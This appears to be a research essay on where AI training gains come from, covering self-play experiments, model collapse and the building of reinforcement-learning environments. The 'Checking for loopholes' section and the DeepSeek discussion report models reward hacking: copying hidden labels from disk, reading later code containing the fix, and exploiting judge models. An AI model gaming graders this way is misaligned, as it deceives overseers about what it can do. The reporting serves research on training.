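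The recipes probably matter more at scale than the experiment shows. Patel and Han argue that the recipes mainly helped by making enormous training runs possible, because they kept the runs stable and used memory better. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives an example. The original Transformer could in principle process a text of any length, but on anything but fairly short texts its memory demands would have left the chips almost idle. Later redesigns made long texts practical, and an experiment on short texts doesn't measure that benefit.

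### Filtered, model-written and expert-made data

Improving data involves several activities that need very different amounts of expert time. Filtering public text needs almost none beyond the time people spent writing it. The 12-fold gain is mostly of this kind, because most of the corpora in that experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Model-written data can save even more compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. This method, called distillation, reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, so it is weak evidence of how the most capable models gained new ones. The smaller model's score also can't be used to determine how much of the larger one's skill came from paid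 experts.

None of the gain measured in these studies can be attributed to expert-made data. Ho and colleagues studied models from 2023 or earlier, before the large-scale move to expert teams that Mercor dates to around 2024, and excluded everything after pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test data of any kind, and Patel and Han say they didn't investigate data from human experts. We therefore can't tell from these measurements whether expert data contributed a great deal to recent models or nothing at all.

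One result of the swap experiment suggests that its test would be a poor measure of expertise anyway. The Pile, a 2020 corpus, is unusually rich in specialists' writing, including medical and scientific papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, but it did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to how little of that material helps with easy questions about ordinary English prose. An experiment to measure the value of a biologist's judgement would need questions that only a biologist could answer.

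Published estimates of yearly progress give a rough upper limit on how much paid expert data has contributed. Laboratories use this data mainly after pretraining, so its effect should appear in the difference between progress in pretraining and progress overall. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of a factor of 3 a year for pretraining, and of 3.5 and 10 a year for all stages together. The later stages would then contribute a factor of between 1.2 and 3.3 a year, which is between about an eighth and a half of the total on a logarithmic scale. Experts' share must be smaller, because that contribution also includes better training algorithms, model-written data and programs that check answers. The limit is uncertain because the estimates come from different methods and the 3.5 rests mostly on pretraining data.

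Data and algorithms are also hardest to separate in the later stages. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, produced a gain of about tenfold on tests such as graduate-level science questions. New reinforcement learning methods made this possible, but Beren considers it substantially a breakthrough in data as well. Earlier training, in his view, had made the models good enough to solve some problems by themselves, so reinforcement learning had successes to reward. One way to test this would be to train the same base model with old and new reinforcement learning methods, each with and without the expert-written tasks and demonstrations, but no published study has done so.

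### Why past gains may not repeat

Even a precise figure for the past wouldn't show what AI research will need in future, because a filter can remove bad text only once. If only one token in ten teaches a model anything useful, a perfect filter could cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. Laboratories would keep that saving, but filtering would add no further gains in later years.

The corpora in the swap experiment are approaching such a limit, since most are selections from the same archive. Patel and Han describe this as using up a finite stock. If recipes kept improving at the same pace but data stopped improving, the yearly gain in their experiment would fall from 1.57 times to about 1.24 times.

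If the easy gains from data slowed down, laboratories would have several options, only some of which involve experts. They could pay for new text and tasks, which would make experts more important even though past gains from cheap filtering had made them seem unnecessary. They could also have models write more of the data, or look for algorithms that learn more from the data they already have. Beren thinks algorithms may contribute more as the gains from data slow, and he saw some early signs of this in 2025, in new architectures from DeepSeek and Google and a new optimizer called Muon. Ho and Whitfill say AI systems could also improve data themselves by checking and filtering it, inventing more varied problems and helping to build RL environments. So even if all past progress had come from data, people might not be needed to continue it.

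Some of the gains from expert data may also be one-time gains. Once a model has learned from demonstrations by paid experts how to lay out a proof or follow a complicated instruction, it can write similar demonstrations for its successor, though this works less well for skills it still lacks.

Beren himself is more pessimistic. He compares current practice to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers hand-coded specialists' reasoning. Laboratories now collect worked examples and build practice environments for one skill after another. He takes the need for so much of this work as a sign that models still lack the core ability to learn that general intelligence would require. Covering all human knowledge this way would be slow and extremely expensive, so he now expects a generally intelligent system somewhat later than he used to. Like Patel's hardest cases, this argument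 applies more to the whole economy than to AI research.

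## Training experiments that remove or replace human data

Training experiments can show how well a model does without a particular kind of human data, which records of past progress can't. Researchers can remove that data, keep the rest, and compare the result with a model trained on everything. Models in such experiments have learned Go, competition mathematics and programming without human demonstrations, and sometimes without problems written by humans. However, all the language models among them were first pretrained on human text, and the clearest gains came on tasks whose answers a program could check.

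### Go without human games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, learned first from the moves of strong human players and then from games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) removed the human games in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and started with random moves.

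In each position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network gives a probability p for every move and an estimate v of who will win. A search guided by the network then runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, and produces a second set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess. At the end of the game the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1. Training adjusts the network to minimise

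(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term improves the network's prediction of the winner, and the second moves its first guess towards the result of the search. The better network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. That score exaggerates the effect of dropping human data, because the two programs also had different networks. When Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same games, two design changes each added about 600 Elo points. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning 75% of games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, was rated 1,446 Elo points above the older program, so network design could explain most of the gap.

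DeepMind also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design to predict human experts' moves. It played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. Because this network learned only from human games and not from self-play, AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison. It used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but also had human games and hand-designed features. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of their 100 games, so human data gave no lasting advantage to a program that could also play millions of games against itself.

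Go is unusually well suited to training without human data. The rules determine the winner of every game exactly, with almost no computation, and search always gives the network better moves to imitate than its own. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Language tasks, by contrast, often have no reliable automatic check, as *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

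### Reasoning without demonstrations

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar experiment that the Chinese company DeepSeek ran on a language model. To make a model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the demonstrations that usually come before reinforcement learning. It gave the pretrained model problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and rewarded it only for a correct final answer in the required format.

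The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the training algorithm scored each attempt against the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and a positive Aᵢ makes that attempt more likely in future. If a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and four attempts succeed, each success has an Aᵢ of +1.7 and each failure −0.6. If only one succeeds, its Aᵢ is +3.9, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one.

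R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million attempts. The model began to write much longer solutions, check its own steps and try alternatives, although DeepSeek gave it no examples of these behaviors after pretraining.

R1-Zero did without demonstrations, but it still relied on human text, human problems and reliable checks. Its base model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including many worked solutions and many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this text enabled the model to produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. People also wrote most of the about 80,000 prompts that DeepSeek lists for training reasoning, which came largely from examinations, programming contests, puzzles and bug reports.

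R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the pretrained model on a few thousand demonstrations before reinforcement learning. These demonstrations began as R1-Zero's solutions, filtered for correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

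| Test | Reinforcement learning only (R1-Zero) | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 53.3 |

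The most useful comparison, between the first and third columns, shows that adding demonstrations before reinforcement learning made the model much better at following instructions and editing code but slightly worse at mathematics and science. After two more stages of training, the finished R1 was only 1.9 points ahead of R1-Zero on the AIME and still behind it on graduate-level science.

In the second column, a few thousand demonstrations took the model most of the way from 15.6% to R1-Zero's score on the AIME. R1-Zero had worked out the solutions in those demonstrations by trial and error, and the annotators mainly changed their presentation, so the gain is weak evidence for the power of human examples.

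### Models that write their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also removed the human-written problems. One language model invents programming tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks its work. Each task has three parts: a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, if the program returns the second-largest number in a list and the input is [4, 9, 2], the output is 4.

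The model sees a few of its earlier tasks and an instruction to produce something different, then proposes a program and an input. Python runs the program twice. The task is valid if the program finishes without an error, gives the same output both times and uses no software packages from a list of risky ones. The model then gets the task with one part missing. It may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write the program from a short description and some examples. Python checks the answer. If the model had to write the program, Python tests it on further examples so that the model can't just memorise the ones it saw.

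The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the fraction of attempts at its task that succeed:

reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

The model receives a reward of 0.875 for inventing a task that is solved in one attempt out of eight, and 0.125 for one solved in seven. It therefore learns to invent tasks that it can only just solve, and the tasks get harder as it improves.

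Zhao and colleagues compared their models with models trained by reinforcement learning on problems collected by people. Their best model with 7 billion weights averaged 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests, 1.8 points above the previous best of that size. Those two models had different starting points, so the table compares only models that began as the same pretrained model.

| Starting model | Score before | After human problems | After its own problems |
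|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.3 (8,500 problems) or 48.6 (57,000 problems) | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 44.3 (22,000 problems) | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 20.5 | 19.2 |

Self-made problems were clearly better only for the coding model. For the ordinary Qwen model, training on them gave slightly better results than training on 8,500 human problems, but worse results than training on 57,000. Human problems in a given subject also remained better training for that subject. Another model that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder and trained on 484,000 human problems scored 45.8 on the mathematics tests, while the self-taught model scored 39.1. Different teams trained these models, so some of the differences may come from training settings.

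Many subjects have no equivalent of Python for checking answers automatically. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote instead. It trains two copies of a pretrained model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p is the fraction of answers that match the label, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, which is highest when half of them match, minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. The Solver then trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers matched the label.

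After three rounds of R-Zero, a model with 4 billion weights improved from 42.6 to about 49 on seven mathematics benchmarks. It reached only 45.0 when the Challenger, which writes the questions, was not trained, so learning to write good questions accounted for more than half of the gain. Human labels were still useful afterwards, and fine-tuning on them worked better for models that had already been trained with R-Zero.

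### Where the gains stop

AlphaGo Zero improved steadily during its training, but R-Zero's models eventually got worse as training continued. The smallest model Huang and colleagues tested, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after one round, and the largest, with 4 billion, peaked after three.

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the R-Zero loop for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model. They tested it on 500 mathematics problems it had not trained on, gave it eight attempts at each, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

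| Round | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

The third column shows that by round 15 the model failed all eight attempts at many problems it could have solved at its peak, so its decline went beyond more frequent mistakes. Wang and colleagues found the same rise, plateau and decline in all six self-training methods they ran, including Absolute Zero.

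Wrong labels are one cause. Suppose the Solver answers a question correctly three times out of ten and gives the same wrong answer five times. The vote picks the wrong answer, the question passes the filter, and training makes the mistake more common. In *Learning What to Practice* (2026), when a Challenger could explore freely, the accuracy of voted labels, measured against human-verified answers, fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. A method that kept a record of the model's errors and filtered questions more strictly did better, but its gains also ended after five rounds. But labels became more accurate over three rounds in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), where the model labelled questions from a pool instead of inventing harder ones each time.

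The proposer and solver can also learn the same mistake. *False Frontiers* (2026) describes this in search agents, which answer questions by looking things up. If the proposer misreads a document, it writes a question with a wrong label, and the solver learns the wrong answer. When the proposer repeats the error, the solver agrees with it, and both earn a reward. Voting on the labels removed only part of the problem. The paper proposes scoring each group of documents with a solver that has never trained on labels from that group.

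Absolute Zero declined in Wang and colleagues' test although Python checks its answers, so even perfect labels wouldn't be enough to prevent a decline. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes such declines to repetition. R-Zero penalizes questions with similar wording, but a model can still ask for the same reasoning in different words or return to questions from earlier rounds. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a loop stalls when it produces more data without anything new to learn from.

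Wang and colleagues measured this by fitting a small language model to the training data after each round and checking how much harder the next round's data was for it to predict. In the 15-round run, the difference fell to zero in round 3, just before accuracy peaked. They then gave more weight to unfamiliar examples and stopped training once little new material appeared. This raised the average on seven mathematics benchmarks to 53.55, compared with 48.94 for R-Zero and 42.58 before any self-training. Adding selected problems from outside the loop raised it to 55.67.

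Better design of the loop therefore gained 4.6 points over R-Zero, and outside data added about two more. The outside data doesn't have to come from paid experts. Liu and colleagues suggest letting the model look for new information and new sources of tasks, and SPICE has models write questions about existing documents. *Dr. Zero* (2026) claims that its search agents, trained without any curated questions, match or beat agents trained with them. Methods that draw on documents still rely on human writing, but nobody has to write it for the laboratory.

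Larger models may be able to keep improving for longer. Absolute Zero's gain rose from 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights to 13.2 for one with 14 billion, and R-Zero's larger models began to decline later. But R1-Zero has 671 billion weights, so these experiments used much smaller models than laboratories do.

### Model judges in place of human ones

Experts also grade answers, and models can take over some of that work. In the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek needed a reward for general helpfulness, which no program can check. It had its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times, in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It then trained a reward model on 66,000 such pairs.

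During that stage, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests whether a judge prefers its answers, and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, a similar test. But a GPT-4 model judges ArenaHard, and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to collect preference judgments from V3. Some of the gain may therefore reflect answers that model judges score highly rather than answers that people find helpful.

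DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because with longer use the model could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes (reward hacking). For tasks without a reliable reward, it still had human annotators create demonstrations.

Rubrics make a model's grading more specific. In *SCOPE* (2026), a Challenger writes open-ended tasks for a Solver, whose reward depends partly on a rubric. The researchers compared this with training on curated prompts, using three families of models and three rounds of training. Training on the Challenger's tasks did as well or better in eight of the nine comparisons and half a point worse in the ninth. Gains shrank from round to round with both the Challenger's tasks and the curated human prompts.

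This is evidence that models can write useful tasks even when the answers aren't simply right or wrong. But the experiment varied who wrote the tasks, so it doesn't show how much worse a model becomes when a model's rubric replaces a specialist's, which is what a laboratory would want to know. *J-Zero* (2026) goes further by training the judge in the same loop as the Challenger and the Solver. That removes another human role, but all three can then drift together. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a systematic study which found that self-play normally collapses when nothing filters the training data or ties the reward to reality.

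### Model-written text and model collapse

None of the language-model experiments so far removed the human text used in pretraining. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues gave a reason to think model-written text can't simply replace it. They trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before, and found what they called model collapse: rare material disappeared first, and the output of later models became narrower and less accurate.

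A simple example shows how it happens. Suppose a model has to learn only one number, the average height of a population. The first generation learns from n real measurements, so its estimate has an error with variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of people's heights. It then generates n imaginary heights around its estimate, and the next generation learns from those. Each generation adds a new error of the same size. If every generation sees only the latest data, the variance of the total error after t generations is

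t × σ²/n

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers don't have to throw away old data. If the real measurements and all the imaginary ones stay in the training set, the newest batch makes up only 1/t of the data by generation t, so its error moves the estimate only 1/t as far. The variance is then

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) × σ²/n

which never exceeds 1.65 × σ²/n. After 100 generations, replacing the data has multiplied the original variance by 100, while accumulating it has multiplied the variance by only 1.63. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in experiments with language models that accumulation prevented collapse there too.

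A model can avoid collapse without improving. In the example, 100 batches of real measurements would have cut the estimate's variance to a hundredth of its original value. The imaginary batches made the estimate slightly worse because they contained no new information about anyone's height. Synthetic text can improve a model only if something adds information, such as a test suite that rejects faulty code, a stronger model or a person.

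Laboratories train on mixtures of human and model-written text. DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic text to V3's pretraining data, but the web pages it used contained some, and V3 was still good enough to serve as the base model for R1-Zero. Qwen3's developers deliberately added large amounts of model-written mathematics and code. In a later stage of R1's training, DeepSeek fine-tuned on filtered solutions from its own model together with other data, and the code-editing score rose from 25.6 to 44.8. These cases show that model collapse is avoidable in practice. But each mixture still contained a great deal of human text, so none of them shows what would happen if that share became very small.

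The decline in self-training may be a related problem. R-Zero builds a new training set each round, which is closer to replacing data than to accumulating it. In Wang and colleagues' run, the number of different correct solutions fell by almost half after the peak. They cite this kind of collapse as one of several existing explanations for the decline.

### How much of AI research can work this way

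Some AI research, such as debugging or training a small model as fast as possible, closely resembles the tasks in these experiments because a program can score it. A laboratory could probably do without most human demonstrations for such work, and models could write some of the tasks.

The check also has to be fast and inexpensive. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and it reports no large improvement over V3 in that area. Many AI experiments take much longer than a software test. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had required an experiment taking one chip-hour, at $2 per chip-hour, the experiments would have cost about $11 million. At 1,000 chip-hours each, they would have cost about $11 billion. A laboratory could afford to teach a model to choose tiny experiments this way, but not experiments close to the size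 of a frontier training run.

A model might not have to train on tasks that need a lot of compute if skills learned on less demanding tasks carried over to them. There is some evidence that skills transfer between subjects. Absolute Zero trained only on programming tasks, yet it raised the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Models trained on human programming problems gained only 0.65 points on average. R-Zero's training on mathematics raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on general reasoning tests from 26.3 to 31.2. But these tests, like the training tasks, have definite answers.

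Transfer was weaker on tasks where quality is a matter of judgement. Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised R1's AIME score from 59.0 to 74.0, but its AlpacaEval score rose by only 5.7 points and its ArenaHard score fell by 3.8. Choosing experiments may be even less like mathematics than writing a helpful answer is, since even experienced researchers disagree about which experiments are worth running.

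The proposers in Absolute Zero and R-Zero learn one small part of research taste, which is picking problems with uncertain outcomes. A researcher also has little reason to run an experiment whose result is obvious. But many experiments with unpredictable results would be useless. A researcher also wants the answer to matter, and neither proposer's reward depends on whether it does.

None of these studies tested whether a model chose better AI experiments after training. A laboratory could test this with its own records by hiding the results of past experiments and asking several models which ones would have been most worth running. It could then compare a model trained only on checkable tasks with one that had also learned from researchers' choices. If the two did equally well on projects that neither had seen, that would be much better evidence that research taste doesn't have to come from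 human examples than any mathematics score.

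## How experts and models share the work of building training tasks

Models can learn a lot from tasks that a program scores, but someone has to build those tasks. For coding and small machine-learning problems, models now do most of this work, and in some projects no expert works on any individual task. Laboratories still pay experts mainly to decide what counts as good work when no program can check it.

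For example, a laboratory might want a model to practise improving machine-learning code. It could give the model a program that looks for unusual rows in a table, such as fraudulent payments, and ask it to make the program more accurate within a fixed number of steps. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had GPT-5 build hundreds of tasks of this kind, on topics that included finding anomalies in tables.

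### Choosing the task

Whoever chooses a training task has to judge whether the skill is worth practising and whether current models can almost do it. AI researchers may not be the best people to make that judgment. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a very heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can be better than an AI researcher at finding the limit of what models can do. A start-up founder said that writing tasks depends more on knowledge of the field and skill at prompting than on machine-learning skill.

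Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 choose the topics. It proposed 1,000 in batches, with the earlier ones in view to avoid repeats, then wrote a task description and suggested a dataset for each. A program searched for each dataset on the public site Hugging Face and dropped the 86 topics without a good match. In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026), a language model turned three job postings, in finance, robotics and drug development, into 30 open-ended research assignments.

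Both methods need almost no expert time, but they can only produce tasks that the model can already describe or that an employer has written down. A job posting may list experiment design as a duty, but it won't include how a good researcher decides which experiments to skip.

### Setting up the software

The program, its data and its software libraries then have to run together on a fresh machine. According to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), this step accounts for most of the manual effort in making datasets of coding tasks. An engineer has to resolve conflicts between library versions, find the command that runs the tests, and package everything so that many copies can run at once.

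Models have become much better at setting up working environments. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that raised the success rate of automatic set-up from 16.5% to 57.2% and produced over 100,000 working environments in 12 programming languages. *EnvAgent* (2026) presents a group of AI agents that plan what a repository needs, write the set-up instructions and repair them when the build fails. The agents got an average of 43.5 of 54 repositories running, some of them research code, compared with 23.5 for the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code.

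Automatic set-up is also cheap. The 45,320 coding environments in *daVinci-Env* (2026) cost about $891,000 to build, or roughly $20 each. By contrast, SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website built by overseas developers often costs about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of Slack. One website copy can serve hundreds of tasks, which lowers the cost per task. Most AI research happens in code editors and on command lines, so training a model for it requires few such copies.

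For the anomaly task, GPT-5 wrote the starting program, the scoring script and the settings. It then attempted the task, and if something crashed, it either used the error message to repair the code or rewrote it from scratch. Cai and colleagues mixed the two methods because they found that always repairing the code tended to preserve a bad design, while always restarting threw away useful work. Of the 914 candidate tasks that reached this stage, 555 (61%) ended up running.

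### Writing the tests or the rubric

The grader for the anomaly task is simple. The script keeps some labelled rows hidden and measures how many the improved program gets right.

Many coding tasks come with a grader that a programmer already wrote. When programmers fix a bug in a public project, they often add tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. *GLM-5* (2026) describes an automatic pipeline that collects such fixes, rebuilds the surrounding software and extracts the tests. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports roughly 800,000 tasks, many of them from public fixes, and *Change2Task* (2026) derives several tasks from one piece of a project's history so that they can share a set-up. These tasks contain a lot of human expertise that the laboratory doesn't have to commission.

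A written argument has no such test. Suppose the model must also submit a report explaining why its new method works. A rubric could give one point for a fair comparison with the original program and another for checking that the improvement holds with a different random seed. Such a rubric might contain over a dozen criteria, according to *Feeding the machine*, which helps explain why writing one can take ten hours or more. In a medical benchmark OpenAI published, a question about an unresponsive neighbour has 19 criteria, including advice to check for a pulse and to find a defibrillator.

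Brendan Foody, the head of Mercor, gave a similar figure in a talk published by Sequoia Capital. His example was a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour, so it costs $1,500 before Mercor adds its margin. Prices run from $50 to $10,000. He said a model can help by drafting documents and showing the expert where an attempt went wrong, but it can't write the criteria alone. For example, if a laboratory wants to improve Anthropic's Fable, Fable might get half the criteria for its own mistakes wrong, which would make them too noisy to train on.

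Mercor makes money from experts' hours, so Foody has a financial reason to say this. The exceptions he gave are more credible because they go against that interest. He said that coding tasks sometimes don't need human writers, that in cybersecurity an attacking model and a defending model can score each other, and that a weaker model can learn from tasks a stronger one writes.

The average task probably takes less than ten hours. Foody also said that some frontier laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At ten hours each, two such laboratories would need 3 million hours of work a quarter, more than the 2.5 million hours that Mercor's whole network worked in the second quarter of 2026.

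### Checking for loopholes

In the anomaly task, a model might find the hidden labels on the disk and copy them. Barber and Denain's interviewees had seen models look up solutions online or read a later version of the code that already contained the bug fix. They consistently ranked resistance to this kind of cheating first among the qualities of a good environment, and one founder said achieving it takes "many many iterations". Mercor has the model attempt each task ten times, scores the attempts, and uses both AI checkers and human reviewers to see whether the scores make sense.

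Models that build environments also take shortcuts. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* warns that simple checks can accept environments that never run the intended tests. Qwen's developers found that their environment-building agents exploited similar shortcuts, so they filtered out graders that didn't work and trained a separate model to build better environments.

Good evidence on error rates is scarce. *CrossEnv* (2026) reports a check of 100 automatically built tasks that require models to complete long jobs with software tools. The reference solution ran and received full marks every time, so the true failure rate is probably below about 3%. On the subsets tested, solutions that left out a required step failed to get full marks. That rules out the most obvious loophole, but a model under training will try thousands of less obvious ones. Cai and colleagues' automatic check was weaker,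 because it only established that a task ran to the end and returned a finite score, so a task that rewarded cheating could still pass.

Bad environments can waste a lot of computing power. The forum post *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* describes the argument that companies have so far scaled up reinforcement learning on very poor environments because they couldn't find enough decent ones quickly. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "everyone" has a model throw together a buggy copy of a website that is useless for training. If that is common, the number of environments a company owns doesn't reliably indicate how many are useful.

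### Adjusting the difficulty

A lab can measure a task's difficulty by running the current model on it many times. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, and a second expert may have to check by solving it without seeing the answer.

Cai and colleagues gave GPT-5 up to 256 attempts at each of their 555 tasks. It consistently improved on the starting program in 175 tasks and sometimes did so in another 185. In 123 it produced valid solutions but never beat the starting program, and in 72 it produced nothing valid. If beating the starting program counts as a pass, GPT-5 could learn through reinforcement learning only from the 185 tasks with mixed results, which represent fewer than one in five of the original topics. Someone would have to work out whether the 195 tasks it never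 passed are hard or broken.

### What the finished tasks teach

Cai and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models, all from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, on about 17,000 of GPT-5's better attempts at the tasks. They then tested the models on two existing benchmarks of machine-learning research.

| Model | MLGym, before | MLGym, after | MLAgentBench, before | MLAgentBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
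| Qwen3-4B | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.42 |

All three models improved on both benchmarks, though the scores varied considerably between repeated evaluations. However, the small models were copying a much stronger one, which a laboratory with the best model can't do. Foody agrees that experts aren't necessary when there is a much stronger model to copy. The method doesn't depend on GPT-5, since Qwen3-32B also worked as the teacher for the two larger models, but Qwen3-32B was still bigger than both of them.

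Foody also reports that training the open model GLM 4.7 on 1,800 tasks that experts helped to build raised its score on corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%. The computing cost about $500,000. At $1,500 per task, the expert labour would have cost $2.7 million, more than five times as much.

These two results can't show which kind of task teaches a model more, because the models, subjects and tests were all different. The fairest comparisons so far come from the self-training experiments, in which training on model-written tasks sometimes worked better than training on human-written problems and sometimes worse. A comparable test for AI research would train one copy of a model on expert-built research tasks and another on automatically built ones, at equal cost.

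### McIntyre and the shortage of specialists

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several frontier AI companies. He told Transformer that a lack of human expertise severely limits this work. His company was making tasks that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Writing them requires red-teamers, people skilled at attacking AI systems, and there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire." He said that for now, if a company goes too fast, "you'll just produce slop," though this might eventually change.

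McIntyre benefits if customers believe that good environments are scarce, but his company's hiring is consistent with what he says. The company advertised for an *AI Red Teamer* with a record of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), and few people can have had such a record for long.

One founder quoted by Barber and Denain disagreed that experts are scarce, saying that "finding the experts isn't that hard" and that the real problem is managing them and checking their work. Both accounts could be accurate, since there are far more accountants than expert red-teamers. The difference matters for automation because models can already help check work, including by catching contractors who secretly have a chatbot do it. A shortage of people with a rare skill is harder to fix with a model that doesn't have the skill yet.

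### Mechanize's plan to have models rebuild software

Mechanize, the start-up that Google was reportedly buying, sells environments and training data and says it aims to automate the whole economy. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (May 2025) set out a two-stage plan. A model would first train on data from professionals, so that it could succeed at some tasks, and then practise in environments much richer than existing ones. They admitted that some qualities would be hard to grade, such as whether code is easy to maintain or whether an early decision will cause trouble later.

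A month later, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) proposed "replication training" as a way to get many more tasks. The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program, such as an encryption tool with 10,000 lines of code, and has to write a program that behaves identically. The original program supplies the right answers. Because so much software already exists, a company could make a huge number of these tasks without asking experts to invent them, although Barnett and colleagues say that writing thorough tests still takes substantial engineering effort.

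They estimated that spending as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining would require tasks that take people about 10,000 years to complete. They assumed that DeepSeek-R1 trained on 600,000 problems of five minutes each, or about six years of work, and scaled up the compute a thousandfold. DeepSeek lists only about 80,000 prompts for this training, which would reduce the estimate to less than 1,000 years.

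Either total would be manageable if building a task took much less time than doing it. Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours, and Mercor's experts were working at a rate of 10 million hours a year in mid-2026. If they spent an hour building each hour of task, the whole set would take them almost nine years, but if they spent six minutes, it would take under a year. Replication tasks should meet this condition, because a program that took someone months to write can be turned into a task in far less time.

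Much of the engineering in AI research would suit replication training. A model could rebuild a data-loading library or an optimizer and compare its output with the original's. It couldn't learn to choose the next experiment this way, because there is no reference program to compare its choice with. Barnett and colleagues themselves doubt that replication training would be enough for open-ended work and high-level management.

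By August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu were arguing for expensive tasks. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025), they calculated that a future task would use $480 of computing in one training run, from 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. They thought it made little sense to spend $2,400 on computing over five runs for a task that cost $100 to make. They predicted that within about a year, laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task and rely on full-time specialists who spend months on the work.

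The calculation uses the price customers pay for a model's output. A company's own computing may cost it a third as much, which would bring the total down to about $800. The forecast was partly right. Barber and Denain heard that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and Foody's example of a custom order was $2,000 per task. But Mechanize also expected developers of coding models to move away from cheap tasks, and they have kept generating them by the hundred thousand.

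### Why AI research is both an easy and a hard case

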